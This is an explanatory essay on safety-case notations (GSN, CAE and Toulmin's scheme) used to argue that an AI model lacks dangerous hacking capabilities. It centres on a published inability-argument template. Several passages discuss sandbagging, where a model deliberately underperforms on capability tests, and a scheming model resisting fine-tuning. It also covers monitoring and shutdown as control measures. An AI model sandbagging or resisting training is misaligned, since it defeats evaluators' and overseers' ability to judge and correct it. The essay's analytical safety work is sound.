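# Safety-case notations for arguing that an AI system lacks dangerous capabilities

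## Safety cases, inability arguments and their notations

A safety case is a document in which a system's developer or operator argues, step by step and from evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms write them, and since 2024 several groups of researchers have drafted them for advanced AI models. The simplest kind for an AI model rests on an inability argument, the argument that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. Developers test the model on tasks that resemble the harmful ones, and if it does badly, they infer that nobody could use it to do serious damage.

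That inference has more steps than it seems to. Engineers in older industries lay out such steps as diagrams, with each claim in its own box and lines connecting it to its support. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) are two widely used notations for these diagrams.

### The four parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope, and sketches a case for a hypothetical AI model. The objective is the level of safety to reach. In the sketch, it is a probability below one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths. The argument is a hierarchy of claims that together imply the system meets the objective. The evidence supports the lowest claims in the hierarchy, and can include material such as test reports,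 findings from external red-teaming, and records of expert advice.

The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds. In the sketch, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and the developer allows for a year of expected gains from better prompts and surrounding software. Once actual gains exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that a case with this content would be sound.

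A safety case differs from a set of test results or a completed checklist because it includes an argument for why the evidence shows that the system is safe. The developer has the burden of proof, so the system counts as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. Typically the developer writes the case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and it then goes to a decision-maker such as a board of directors or a regulator.

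The one-in-ten-million figure deserves some suspicion. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work out a detailed inability argument about hacking, but their objective is to show that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, with no number attached. They omit a number because, they argue, nobody can yet reliably evaluate numerical risk thresholds for such models. A numerical objective would suggest more rigour than the supporting tests have.

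### Where safety cases come from

British nuclear engineers began writing safety cases after the Windscale accident of 1957, and 1965 legislation made them compulsory, as Rushby recounts in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015). According to Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) guidance, a site licence under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

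Disasters and a change in regulatory thinking led other industries to adopt safety cases. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals and leave the methods open. An accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974. An explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 in 1988, and the inquiry recommended safety cases for the whole offshore industry. Rushby writes that reportable offshore accidents in Britain fell by more than 75% within a decade. He does not separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes offshore, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work.

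Early safety cases were prose narratives. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design whose emergency shutdown system relied on computers, and the engineers working on the safety case found that they had no good way to fit computers into it. So they required an explicit argument from the evidence to the goals. Such arguments were hard to follow in prose. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, quoted by Rushby, reported in 1995 that they always had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases before they could understand the reasoning.

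A project at the University of York produced Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. Its users agreed on a standard in 2011 and revised it in 2018 and 2021. The current text is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British non-profit company. The firm Adelard developed Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE).

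Safety cases came late to AI. In August 2024 the British government's AI safety institute (AISI) announced that it would sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed. In November it presented the hacking template by Goemans and colleagues.

### Inability, control and trustworthiness

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort the arguments an AI developer could make into four types. An inability argument is that the system could not cause unacceptable harm in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with ample computing power. A control argument is that the system could not cause the harm given safeguards such as monitoring. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause the harm but will not, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend. In a deference argument, people accept the word of AI advisers that have earned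 their trust. The paper's authors expect developers to move through these types roughly in this order as models grow more capable. This makes sense because a developer cannot argue inability for a model that is able to cause the harm.

The distinction between inability and control affects how evaluators should run their tests. A model that refuses to write malicious code scores zero because it was trained to refuse, even if it is able to write the code. That training is a safeguard, and a determined user may be able to undo it. To make an inability argument, the developer has to remove the refusals, for example by training the model to attempt the task, and then measure how well it does.

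### From a risk model to a test score

Developers design an inability argument from the top down. They start with a risk model, which is a route to harm that specifies who acts, by what means and against what target. In one example from Goemans and colleagues, a person without technical expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure. There are far too many routes to examine them all, so Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the easiest ones. They reason that an AI model too weak for the easiest attacks is unlikely to be a concern for the others.

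Nobody can try out the real attack, so developers choose a proxy task that stands in for the harmful ability and can be tested safely. For example, hacking exercises on practice machines can stand in for an attack on a power grid. Clymer and colleagues require that if the model cannot do the proxy task, it cannot carry out the harmful strategy. The reverse need not hold, so a proxy can be easier than the real attack, as long as anyone able to carry out the attack could also do the proxy. A harder proxy is dangerous because a model can fail it and still be able to help with the harm.

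To judge safety from a score on the proxy task, evaluators need to decide how high a score is too high. They are interested in uplift, the improvement in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from using the model, so they need to know how people do without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that novices with a search engine solve 4 exercises out of 40 and trained apprentices solve 16. If the worry is that the model could make novices as capable as apprentices, the threshold should be 16, or somewhat lower for caution. Without those two baselines, nobody could tell whether a score of 10 is reassuring. Goemans and colleagues think that experiments with people are the ideal source of baselines, though participants may not share the motives or constraints of real attackers.

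The next step is the dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can do something that would enable serious harm. Evaluators can let the model attempt the tasks alone or with hints from a person. They can also give the model to human participants and measure how well the participants do. The version with participants comes closest to measuring uplift, but it is expensive and hard to run well. A skilled user could get more out of the model by building it into software that acts by itself. The automated versions cover this case, which participants at a chat window may miss.

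An inability argument relies on a model failing a test, but the model may fail because the evaluators did not draw out what it can do. Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance on a test, through prompts, tools or further training. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues described supervised fine-tuning as the gold standard for elicitation. The developer trains the model on examples of the task done well and then tests it again. If the model still fails, that is strong evidence that it cannot do the task, at least by the methods in the examples. How much elicitation is enough depends on the risk model. A quick test would catch most of what an amateur could get from a model through a chat window, but a state may have engineers and private training data that the evaluators lack.

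A model might also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Evaluators may then do everything well and still record a misleadingly low score. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues called sandbagging hypothetical and thought that year's leading models were very unlikely to be capable of it. That judgement applies only to those models, so a developer who relies on such a judgement has to make it again for each new model.

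With the score in hand, the reasoning runs back up the path:

1. The model scored below the threshold.
2. If the model could do the proxy tasks well enough to matter, the evaluators would have seen a score at or above the threshold. So it cannot.
3. If the model could give dangerous help along the route in the risk model, it could do the proxy tasks that well. So it cannot give that help.
4. The risk models in the case include every route that matters. So the model cannot help anyone cause serious harm of this kind.

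Only the first line is a measurement; each of the others adds a premise about the world that can't be confirmed from the score. Clymer and colleagues also require that the model stay incapable for as long as it is in use, even as it learns or as people modify it. They think it is particularly difficult to show that the routes are complete, because testers are unlikely to think of every strategy. As a fallback, they propose that the testers should be about as good at finding strategies as the users will be. Even that is hard to show, since users may later give the model better scaffolding (software that gives it tools and lets it work through long tasks), and the testers will probably not have found the best scaffolding for the task.

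### Claims, arguments and evidence

A household example is enough to introduce both notations. A family is about to leave on holiday, and somebody wants to be sure that the house is locked. The reasoning has four statements in it:

- Every outside door is locked.
- The front door is locked.
- The back door is locked.
- The house has no other outside doors.

In CAE a claim is a statement that someone can assess as true or false. "Every outside door is locked" is the top claim, and the statements about the front and back doors are its sub-claims. CAE uses "argument" narrowly, to mean the step that connects a claim to its support, in this case "consider each outside door in turn". Evidence is the material that supports the lowest claims, such as a note that somebody tried both handles at eight o'clock. The statement that there are no other doors is a side-claim, which gives the reason an argument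 step is justified. Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher whose work in the 1950s influenced the pioneers of these methods, called such a reason a warrant.

The step in the example is a decomposition, which splits a claim into parts that together should establish it. A decomposition needs a completeness claim, a side-claim that the parts leave out nothing that matters. If the house has a third, unlocked door through the garage, a burglar can walk in even though the front and back doors are locked and the note about the handles is accurate.

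Inability arguments also depend on substitution, which replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing that is easier to test. Suppose a family at the airport checks a phone app connected to their front door. They replace "the front door is locked" with "the app shows the front door as locked". This step relies on the side-claim that the app correctly reports the state of the lock. Safety cases use proxy tasks in the same way, with a side-claim that the tasks and test conditions represent the real world.

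### Goal Structuring Notation

GSN has six kinds of node. The definitions here follow the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, with the locked house as the example.

| Node | Shape | Role | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | Every outside door is locked |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The way in which sub-goals support a goal | Consider each outside door in turn |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | The note about the handles |
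| Context | Box with rounded ends | Information that limits or explains a goal or strategy | An outside door is one that opens onto the street or garden |
| Assumption | Oval with an A | A statement that the writer deliberately leaves unsupported | The house has no other outside doors |
| Justification | Oval with a J | A reason for including a goal or choosing a strategy | The insurer's terms cover doors only |

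Two connectors join the nodes. SupportedBy, a line with a solid arrowhead, runs from a goal to its sub-goals, strategies or solutions, and from a strategy to sub-goals. InContextOf, a line with a hollow arrowhead, runs from a goal or strategy to a context, an assumption or a justification. An assumption applies to all of the argument beneath the node it is attached to, so the writer does not repeat it lower down, whereas a justification applies only to the node itself. A small hollow diamond under a goal means the writer has not yet developed that goal.

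The definition in a context node can affect whether a claim is true. In the table, the context defines an outside door as one that opens onto the street or garden. The garage door may not count under that definition, so the claim "the house has no other outside doors" could be true even if the garage door is open. Rushby cites an analysis by Patrick Graydon, a NASA researcher, who found three different readings of context nodes and warned that a mismatch between readers could have serious consequences.

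Rushby considers GSN and CAE similar. They use different shapes, and CAE's arrows run up from the support to the claim while GSN's run down. He sees a larger difference in emphasis, with CAE writers putting more work into justifying each step and GSN writers relying more on the diagram's overall structure to make the argument.

For inability arguments, the rules on what a writer may leave out matter more than any of this. A GSN diagram can link a goal directly to its sub-goals, with no strategy, assumption or justification, and still be correct. Rushby objects that readers then supply the missing reason themselves, and different readers may supply different reasons. He regards CAE as stricter, but Adelard's own short introduction, *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, describes the argument node as optional and allows a direct link wherever the approach is straightforward or the audience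 already understands it.

The same introduction lists claims, arguments and evidence but doesn't mention side-claims. Side-claims are part of the standard CAE building blocks that Rushby describes, which pair each type of step with the conditions that make it valid. Someone using these blocks will have to consider at every decomposition whether the subclaims are complete, while someone who knows only the three basic elements can draw the front door, the back door and the top claim without considering it.

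### Deductive and inductive steps

A step is deductive if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. The step about the doors is deductive when it includes the side-claim that there are no other outside doors. If the front and back doors are locked and there are no others, then every outside door is locked. Without the side-claim, the conclusion doesn't follow, because there could be another outside door that is unlocked.

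An inductive step strongly supports its conclusion but does not prove it. For example, someone might conclude that a front door is locked because it did not open when somebody tried the handle. But the door might be stiff, or the person might have pushed when the door opens by pulling. An inability argument has the same form, since it concludes that an AI system cannot do something because people tried to make it do so and failed. Its credibility depends mostly on how well they tried.

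No safety case for a real system is deductive at every step from evidence to conclusion, because testing every path through even a medium-sized program is impossible and the evidence about a system's surroundings is always incomplete. Rushby adds that there is no generally accepted way to grade an inductive argument, so reviewers rely on judgement.

Writers do have some choice about where the doubt lies, though. If they add side-claims until the upper steps are deductive, the remaining doubt moves into separate statements that someone can check. For example, "the house has no other outside doors" is easy to check by walking round the house. In Rushby's aviation example, an engineer who argues that a component is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two must also assume that it has no other mode of operation.

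The lines between goals in a GSN diagram have a surprisingly strong official meaning. According to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, a writer who links a goal to two sub-goals asserts that the sub-goals, if true, are sufficient to establish the goal. The Working Group says explicitly that using GSN does not establish the truth of the argument. A diagram that omits a necessary sub-goal looks as finished as a complete one.

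A safety case for an AI model might omit assumptions such as these: the evaluators got the model's best performance, the model was not sandbagging, the exercises resemble the real task, the threshold is set where the danger starts, and the list of routes to harm does not leave out an easier one. Which of them must be true before a low score supports a claim of inability, and can a writer leave them off the diagram without breaking any rule of the notation?

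## A worked argument from hacking tests to acceptable cyber risk

Most of those assumptions have their own box in the hacking template that Goemans and colleagues published in November 2024. It appears to be the most detailed public inability argument, starting from a test score and ending with the claim that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The model is hypothetical, so the template contains no real scores. Goemans and colleagues used CAE because they thought newcomers would find its diagrams simpler than GSN's.

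In the box labels, C stands for a claim, A for an argument step, E for evidence and D for a defeater, which is a recorded reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the inference between them. A claim label ending in x marks a side-claim. The table follows one branch downwards.

| Step | Inference | Side-claim | Support for the side-claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| From no unacceptable cyber risk (C1.1) to conventional attacks (C2.1) and novel attacks (C2.2) | Decomposition | C2.x: these two kinds cover every cyberattack that matters | None |
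| From conventional attacks (C2.1) to separate risk models (C3.1 onwards) | Decomposition | C3.x: the developer chose the right risk models | Risk modelling or validation by outsiders |
| From one risk model (C3.1) to two suites of hacking tests (C4.1 and C4.2) | Substitution | C4.x: the tests and thresholds are adequate | C5.1, C5.2 and C5.x |
| From the tests to ways of running them (C6.1 onwards) | Decomposition | C6.x: these ways suit the risk model | Expert input |
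| From one way of running them to a score (C7.1) | Substitution | C7.x: the evaluators did not under-elicit the model | C8.1, C8.2 and C8.x |

Two smaller decompositions support C4.x and C7.x. Each has its own completeness claim, C5.x for the tests and C8.x for the elicitation. In the paper, these two claims and C2.x are assumptions without evidence.

### Conventional and novel attacks

The first step splits cyber risk by type of attack. Claim C2.1 is that the system would not uplift attackers who use conventional cyberattacks, in any realistic setting and even without safeguards. C2.2 is that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

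People have seen conventional attacks, so a developer can list the main ones and test whether the model helps with them. Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so the evidence for C2.2 is about what the developer will do after release. The developer monitors the system and the wider threat landscape (E2.1), has a protocol for revising the safety case if a new kind of attack turns up (E2.2), and has another for taking the system offline quickly (E2.3). The safety case lists two defeaters. Harm could come faster than the monitors can notice and respond to it (D2.1), and developers have strong incentives not to shut down their own product (D2.2).

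This part of the template shifts from an inability argument to a control argument, which relies on safeguards, in this case monitoring and emergency shutdown. The argument also fails for a model whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can take the copies offline.

The evidence is also weaker than C2.2, the claim that there is no risk at all, because even perfect monitoring would only limit the damage from a novel attack and would not help its first victims. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) develop this part of the template as an illustration and replace "no risk" with invented limits: the developer takes the system offline within seven days, and a novel attack does no more than $1 billion of damage in that time. They then find that if the monitoring leaves some doubt, it is hard to judge how serious that doubt is for an attack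 that nobody can describe. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) also object to the form of this part, because it links evidence to C2.2 without an argument step.

Goemans and colleagues say that C2.x, the first of the unsupported assumptions, needs no evidence because conventional and novel attacks are opposites and so together cover every attack. That is right if "novel" means "not conventional", but the definitions in their appendix are a little looser. A conventional attack uses techniques that are well understood and currently observed, while a novel one uses speculative AI capabilities for methods that are currently unknown. If researchers have published a technique in detail but no criminal has used it yet, an attack using it is neither conventional, because nobody has observed it, nor novel, because the method is known. A one-line change, defining "novel"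 as "not conventional", would make C2.x true by definition. The attacks that fit neither current definition would then all fall under C2.2, though, and so depend on monitoring instead of tests.

Even with a complete list of attack types, C1.1 doesn't quite follow, because C2.1 is about uplift, which Goemans and colleagues define narrowly. They sort attackers into seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skill to a well-resourced state, and uplift means raising an attacker to a higher tier. If a model lets a criminal send a hundred times as many fraudulent emails of the same quality, the risk goes up, but the criminal stays in the same tier and C2.1 is still true.

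This gap looks large. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modelled nine attack scenarios and separately estimated the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. All four contributed to the estimated increase in risk from AI, and none was the key factor. A claim about skill tiers bears mainly on one of these factors, the chance of success.

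### One risk model and its tests

The next step splits C2.1 into risk models. Goemans and colleagues work out only C3.1, in which a technical non-expert uses the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply. A technical non-expert is someone like a data analyst or engineer who knows little or nothing about cybersecurity. The system could raise this person to the next tier, a cybersecurity apprentice with one to three years of professional experience. Both have up to $1,000 and several weeks for the operation, so they differ mainly in skill.

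The side-claim C3.x is that the developer has justified its choice of risk models. The evidence (E3.1) is risk modelling by authoritative outsiders, or their validation of the developer's own. The defeater (D3.1) is that some attack methods may remain secret for national security reasons. The suggested way to reduce this problem is to work with government cybersecurity agencies.

Two suites of tests then stand in for the attack, one for discovering vulnerabilities (C4.1) and one for exploiting them (C4.2). Both consist of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must find a hidden string of text in a practice system. A computer can grade these because the player either finds the string or doesn't. The discovery challenges progress from finding a known weakness, given a brief description, to finding complex new weaknesses that existing tools would miss.

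Goemans and colleagues call the tests adequate if failure to beat the threshold "in either task suite" means that the risk model is of no concern. This wording could suggest that failing one suite is enough, but the inference makes sense only if the model has to fail both, because an attacker can look up published weaknesses and may need help only with exploiting them.

The claim that the tests are adequate (C4.x) has two parts. C5.1 is that the tasks are strong indicators of the model's ability to help a non-expert under realistic conditions. C5.2 is that the thresholds separate scores that would make a practical difference to an attacker from scores that would not. The evidence for both is experiments and expert judgement (E5.1 and E5.2). Two defeaters also apply here. Commercial pressure may lead evaluators to pick tasks that the model does badly on (D5.1), and a combined score may not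 reflect what the model can do when it combines several skills (D5.2).

C5.2 depends on how well apprentices do without the model, which varies with choices the argument leaves open. The suggested experiment allows people only internet search, but the glossary gives both tiers access to commercial AI models. Apprentices would probably score higher with an AI model than with a search engine alone, so a baseline that follows the glossary would set a higher threshold and make it easier for the new model to pass. The baseline also depends on who counts as an apprentice. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) compares AI with human teams in open hacking contests, and its estimate of the AI's human-equivalent ability changes with the share of top teams counted as experts.

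C5.x is the assumption that tasks and thresholds are the only aspects of the tests that matter. This isn't true by definition, and other aspects are easy to think of. The time and number of attempts a model gets will affect its score, as will the rule for combining results. The paper's own D5.2 comes close to being a counterexample of the last kind, since every task and every threshold could be adequate on its own while the total still misleads. A developer could write down the test conditions and ask an outside expert what is missing. That would count as evidence for C5.x, and it takes so little effort that there's little excuse for leaving the claim unsupported.

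### From inability to a score

Before anyone runs a test, the argument divides once more, by evaluation setup (the model alone, with hints, or with human participants). The side-claim C6.x is that the chosen setups address the risk model. Expert input (E6.1) supports this claim.

A developer who tests only people at a chat window can substantially underestimate what a model can do. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, ran a 24-hour hacking contest with 17 new challenges. They studied 41 participants who could use an AI assistant, and ran AI agents on the same challenges without human help. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. The people often got stuck because they wrote poor prompts or left out context, a problem the agents avoided.

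The last step, a substitution, replaces a claim about what the system can do in a given setup with a claim about what it scored. The new claim, C7.1, is that the system did not score higher than the apprentice baseline in automated tests with human oversight. Its evidence is the test result and a second review to catch errors (E7.1). Barrett and colleagues treat C7.1 as following from this evidence with certainty, which looks plausible for this claim but not for any other on the branch.

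C3.1 rules out raising a non-expert to apprentice level, but C7.1 allows a score equal to the apprentice baseline. If apprentices solve 16 exercises and the model also solves 16, C7.1 is true and C3.1 looks false. C7.1 should require a score below the baseline, preferably by some margin. The error is small, and a reader can catch it because both claims are written out in full.

The side-claim C7.x is that the evaluators did not under-elicit the model. It divides into C8.1, that the evaluators tried hard enough, and C8.2, that the system was not sandbagging.

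For C8.1, the evaluators have to match the effort that the attacker in the risk model could foreseeably make. For the most capable attackers, they should keep improving the prompts, tools and training until further work brings little gain. The evidence includes audits of the organisation and adherence to published guidelines (E8.1), and monitoring of public leaderboards and developer communities for new techniques (E8.2). But people who find an improvement may keep it private (D8.1).

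Supervised fine-tuning (E8.3) supports both C8.1 and C8.2. It has two defeaters. Better training examples, such as those a state might hold, could bring out abilities that the evaluators missed (D8.2), and a scheming model might resist the training after a sudden jump in capabilities (D8.3). The paper suggests setting thresholds conservatively, so that a model with some undetected ability would still not be dangerous.

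C8.x is the claim that there are no other key sources of under-elicitation. It has no evidence, and the paper describes a case that contradicts it. Evaluators may fine-tune a model thoroughly on examples that don't suit it, when the model could have solved the task with a strategy none of them thought of. C8.1 is true because the evaluators made the effort the standard requires, and C8.2 is true because the model wasn't holding anything back, but the score is still too low.

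As with novel attacks, C8.x would be true by definition if C8.1 covered every kind of under-elicitation except sandbagging. But C8.1 would then be a claim about the outcome of the elicitation rather than the effort, and an audit of the evaluators' procedures could not establish it.

### Whether the easiest attacks are easiest for a model

The advice to test at least the easiest risk models, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities, depends on the assumption that a system too weak for these is unlikely to be a concern elsewhere. The AI Security Institute's summary *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* contains a stronger version of this assumption, that a system incapable of the easiest risky actions is "very likely" to be incapable of harder ones.

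This inference is reasonable for people, who usually learn the basics first. Someone who can break into a well-defended power station can almost certainly solve a beginner's exercise. For an AI model, the inference holds only if the model gains abilities in roughly the same order, and there is no obvious reason why training on text and code would produce that order.

Evidence from hacking is mixed on whether the challenges that are hard for people are also hard for AI agents. Tang and colleagues tested twelve combinations of agent software and AI model in their contest and found that difficulty for people did not necessarily match difficulty for agents. For instance, agents struggled with challenges that required a lot of interaction with the environment, which people found comparatively manageable. In *AIRTBench* (2025), a set of security challenges for language models, every model failed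 two of the challenges that took people longest, over 2,000 hours each on average. This fits the human order of difficulty, but three models sometimes solved a challenge that took people about 1,300 hours.

Tests in other fields show a similar pattern. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compares AI models with children on six cognitive tasks. Tasks that were hard for the children tended to be hard for the models, but within a task, the difficulty of individual items for children and models matched only weakly. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that people found easier. Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three human judgements were wrong.

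Neither study is about hacking, so they are weaker evidence here. Together with the contest, they suggest that human difficulty predicts model difficulty on average, with many exceptions. An average gives a safety case little support, because a single hard attack that the model can carry out could make C2.1 false.

The assumption can also fail because a model's usefulness depends on who is using it. If a model is excellent at one part of an attack but poor at the rest, a beginner gets nowhere with it because he can't supply the missing parts. An expert can, so the model may help him a great deal. In the hacking contest, skilled players wrote more detailed prompts and got better results from the assistant, while novices' vague prompts often led to errors. But some beginners used the assistant to learn quickly and solve challenges that would otherwise have been beyond them.

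Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether AI helps low-level or high-level attackers more. This evidence is weak because AI models simulating experts supplied most of the estimates, with one human expert checking for implausible values. Still, it does not support the idea that developers need to check only how much AI helps low-level attackers.

The only evidence cited for the choice of risk models is E3.1, and that kind of risk modelling mostly ranks attacks by how hard they are for human attackers. It doesn't show which attacks are harder for a particular AI model. A developer could partly check this by also running the model on a few harder tasks. If the model fails the easy tasks but solves a hard one, its failure on the easy ones is no longer a reason to believe it would fail the other hard tasks.

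### Adding up acceptable risks

Even if the system passes on every risk model, the total risk is acceptable only if the individually acceptable risks are also acceptable together. In a footnote, Goemans and colleagues assume that this holds for the cyber risk models.

They treat it more openly one level higher, where a full safety case would combine cyber risk with other domains, such as chemical and biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. Side-claim C1.X is that the developer has identified all the major domains and that the risks remain acceptable when combined. The authors expect outside assessors, including governments, to supply the evidence, perhaps alongside standard hazard analyses. A hazard analysis may well find a missing domain, but adding the risks together also requires a common measure.

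The assumption can fail because small risks add up. With ten independent risk models, each with a 1% chance per year of leading to a serious attack, the chance of at least one such attack in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If 1% is the most that anyone would accept, this total is too high, even though each risk is acceptable on its own. To keep the total at 1%, the developer would have to hold each risk to about 0.1%.

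Small improvements along a single route can also multiply. Murray and colleagues model an attack as a series of necessary steps and multiply the chances of success at each step, given success at the previous one. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack has six steps and a model raises the chance of success at each from 50% to 60%. No single improvement looks alarming, but the chance of completing the whole attack roughly triples, from 1.6% to 4.7%. Tests of one skill at a time would easily miss this, and D5.2 records a similar doubt.

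The claims about risk models exclude only help that raises an attacker by a whole tier. This leaves room for smaller improvements in many places at once, which could add up. Murray and colleagues estimated that the leading AI systems of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of their nine scenarios. A footnote is therefore too little support for this assumption, which should be a side-claim at the cyber level too.

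### A threshold without a number

A developer could divide a numerical limit among the risk models, as in the arithmetic above, but can't do the same with "acceptable". This is probably the biggest drawback of the qualitative threshold, which Goemans and colleagues chose because they thought nobody could evaluate a numerical one reliably. They admit that it leaves a lot of room for interpretation. They also regard the acceptable level of risk as a value judgement that has to take the benefits of AI into account, and they leave that judgement to others. The AI Security Institute likewise sets aside the question of what the thresholds should be, noting that governments had agreed in Seoul to work on them together.

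Other researchers have since tried to quantify the risk. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) was a pilot study in which cybersecurity experts turned results on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, into probabilities for a risk model. Later that year, Murray and colleagues estimated yearly economic damage. For one ransomware scenario, they collected estimates from nine human experts and from simulated experts, and the two groups' predicted increases in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

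This evidence supports the doubt expressed in the template that a number would be reliable. But Murray and colleagues make the good point that numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. Two people can accept that a system poses "no unacceptable cyber risk" while their estimates of the damage differ by a factor of ten.

Each claim in the template is also either true or false, with no degree of confidence attached. Goemans and colleagues don't give a separate reason for this, but it suits decomposition, where the upper claim holds if all the parts and the side-claim hold. They accept that a real developer would be more confident in some claims than in others, and they suggest adding probabilities. Barrett and colleagues later tried this and found it difficult.

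Binary claims lose information about how close the result was. With an apprentice baseline of 16, a model that solves 5 exercises and a model that solves 15 both make C7.1 true, and their diagrams would look the same, so a reader of the diagrams alone could not tell which model to worry about. The AI Security Institute rightly thinks that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the threshold, because it becomes less certain that the tests represent the real danger, that the threshold is in the right place and that the model was not sandbagging.

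### A proof of concept

Goemans and colleagues present the template as a proof of concept from 2024 and list what it still lacks. Evaluators need tests that match particular risk models and better experiments on people, since an inability argument loses credibility without reliable data on uplift. The paper names many defeaters but leaves most of the remedies to a full safety case, and it calls for a systematic way to handle and prioritize defeaters. Uplift should also cover larger and more frequent attacks, and perhaps attacks that an AI system carries out by itself. The template also needs degrees of confidence and a way to deal with incompleteness. AI systems are opaque and have a very wide range of capabilities, so it is hard to show that any list of risk models or evaluation setups is complete. Goemans and colleagues call this perhaps the core challenge for safety cases of this kind.

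The AI Security Institute considers the template a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, and expects more capable systems to need further arguments, for example about safeguards. It also notes that a full case would have to cover organisational factors, including safety culture and staff training. It invited developers to apply templates like this one to real systems. A company that builds a product on someone else's AI model could include a safety case for that model in its own. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), the developers of the most advanced models do not currently make such cases available.

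## The same inference in prose, GSN, CAE and Toulmin's scheme

Goemans and colleagues wrote their template in CAE, but the same argument would fit into other notations, and the choice affects which assumptions a writer has to state. The effect is easiest to see by writing one inference in each notation. The example here is the template's central inference, reduced to one suite of tests: the model scored below the apprentice baseline on vulnerability-discovery tasks, so it cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level at finding vulnerabilities. In the same invented figures as before, apprentices working without the model solve 16 of 40 tasks on average, non-experts solve 4, and the model solves 9.

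Six assumptions lie behind the conclusion:

- The tasks represent the real activity of finding vulnerabilities.
- The threshold of 16 is right.
- The evaluators' elicitation was adequate.
- The model did not sandbag.
- The list of risk models is complete.
- The result still holds after people give the model later tools or fine-tuning.

The inference itself doesn't need the risk models to be complete. Someone could be certain that the model doesn't help find vulnerabilities and know nothing about phishing or malware. The developer needs completeness to argue from this result to the higher-level claim that the model is safe. Completeness is on this list because readers of a low score so easily draw that further conclusion. Whether the inference depends on later tools and fine-tuning depends on what "cannot" means, since it could refer to the day of the test or to the whole time the model is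 in use.

### A paragraph in a safety report

In a prose safety report, the inference might look like this:

> Evaluators gave the model standard security tools and ten attempts at each of 40 vulnerability-discovery tasks. It solved 9, while cybersecurity apprentices working without the model solved 16 on average. The model therefore cannot raise a person without security training to apprentice level at finding vulnerabilities.

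The tools and the ten attempts partly address elicitation. The apprentices' score provides a threshold but no reason for choosing it. The other four assumptions are missing, but the paragraph still reads well, because a writer can state all six in prose but doesn't have to state any.

The prose version uses "therefore" in place of the principle that connects its data to its claim. Spinuzzi's reading notes on Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* include the observation that people state their data explicitly but usually leave this principle implicit. That causes little trouble when writer and reader share the principle, but here they may not. One reader may take "cannot" to hold even after a year of new tools, another may take it to hold only for the test, and both could find the paragraph convincing.

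Prose makes it easy to express degrees of doubt. The author can write "very probably cannot", or put "although nobody fine-tuned the model" beside the conclusion it weakens. This works in a paragraph but less well in a 200-page document, which may discuss the tasks in one chapter and the fine-tuning in an appendix. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) compares a reviewer's search for such arguments to "industrial archaeology". A reviewer who finds nothing about sandbagging still has to work out whether the author forgot it or put it somewhere else.

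### The inference in GSN

The smallest valid GSN version has a goal node that states the conclusion and a solution node that refers to the evaluation report. The standard's guidance warns against jumping straight from one to the other and recommends intermediate goals, but the standard doesn't require them.

A more careful writer might draw this:

- Goal G1: The model cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level at finding vulnerabilities.
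  - Context C1: "The model" is the version tested in March, with the tools listed in the evaluation report.
  - Strategy S1: Argument by comparison with the apprentice baseline.
    - Assumption A1: The tasks represent the real activity.
    - Assumption A2: The elicitation was adequate.
    - Assumption A3: The model did not sandbag.
    - Justification J1: An expert panel recommended the apprentices' average score as the threshold.
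    - Goal G2: The model solved 9 of the 40 tasks, and apprentices solved 16 on average.
      - Solution Sn1: Evaluation report, section 4.

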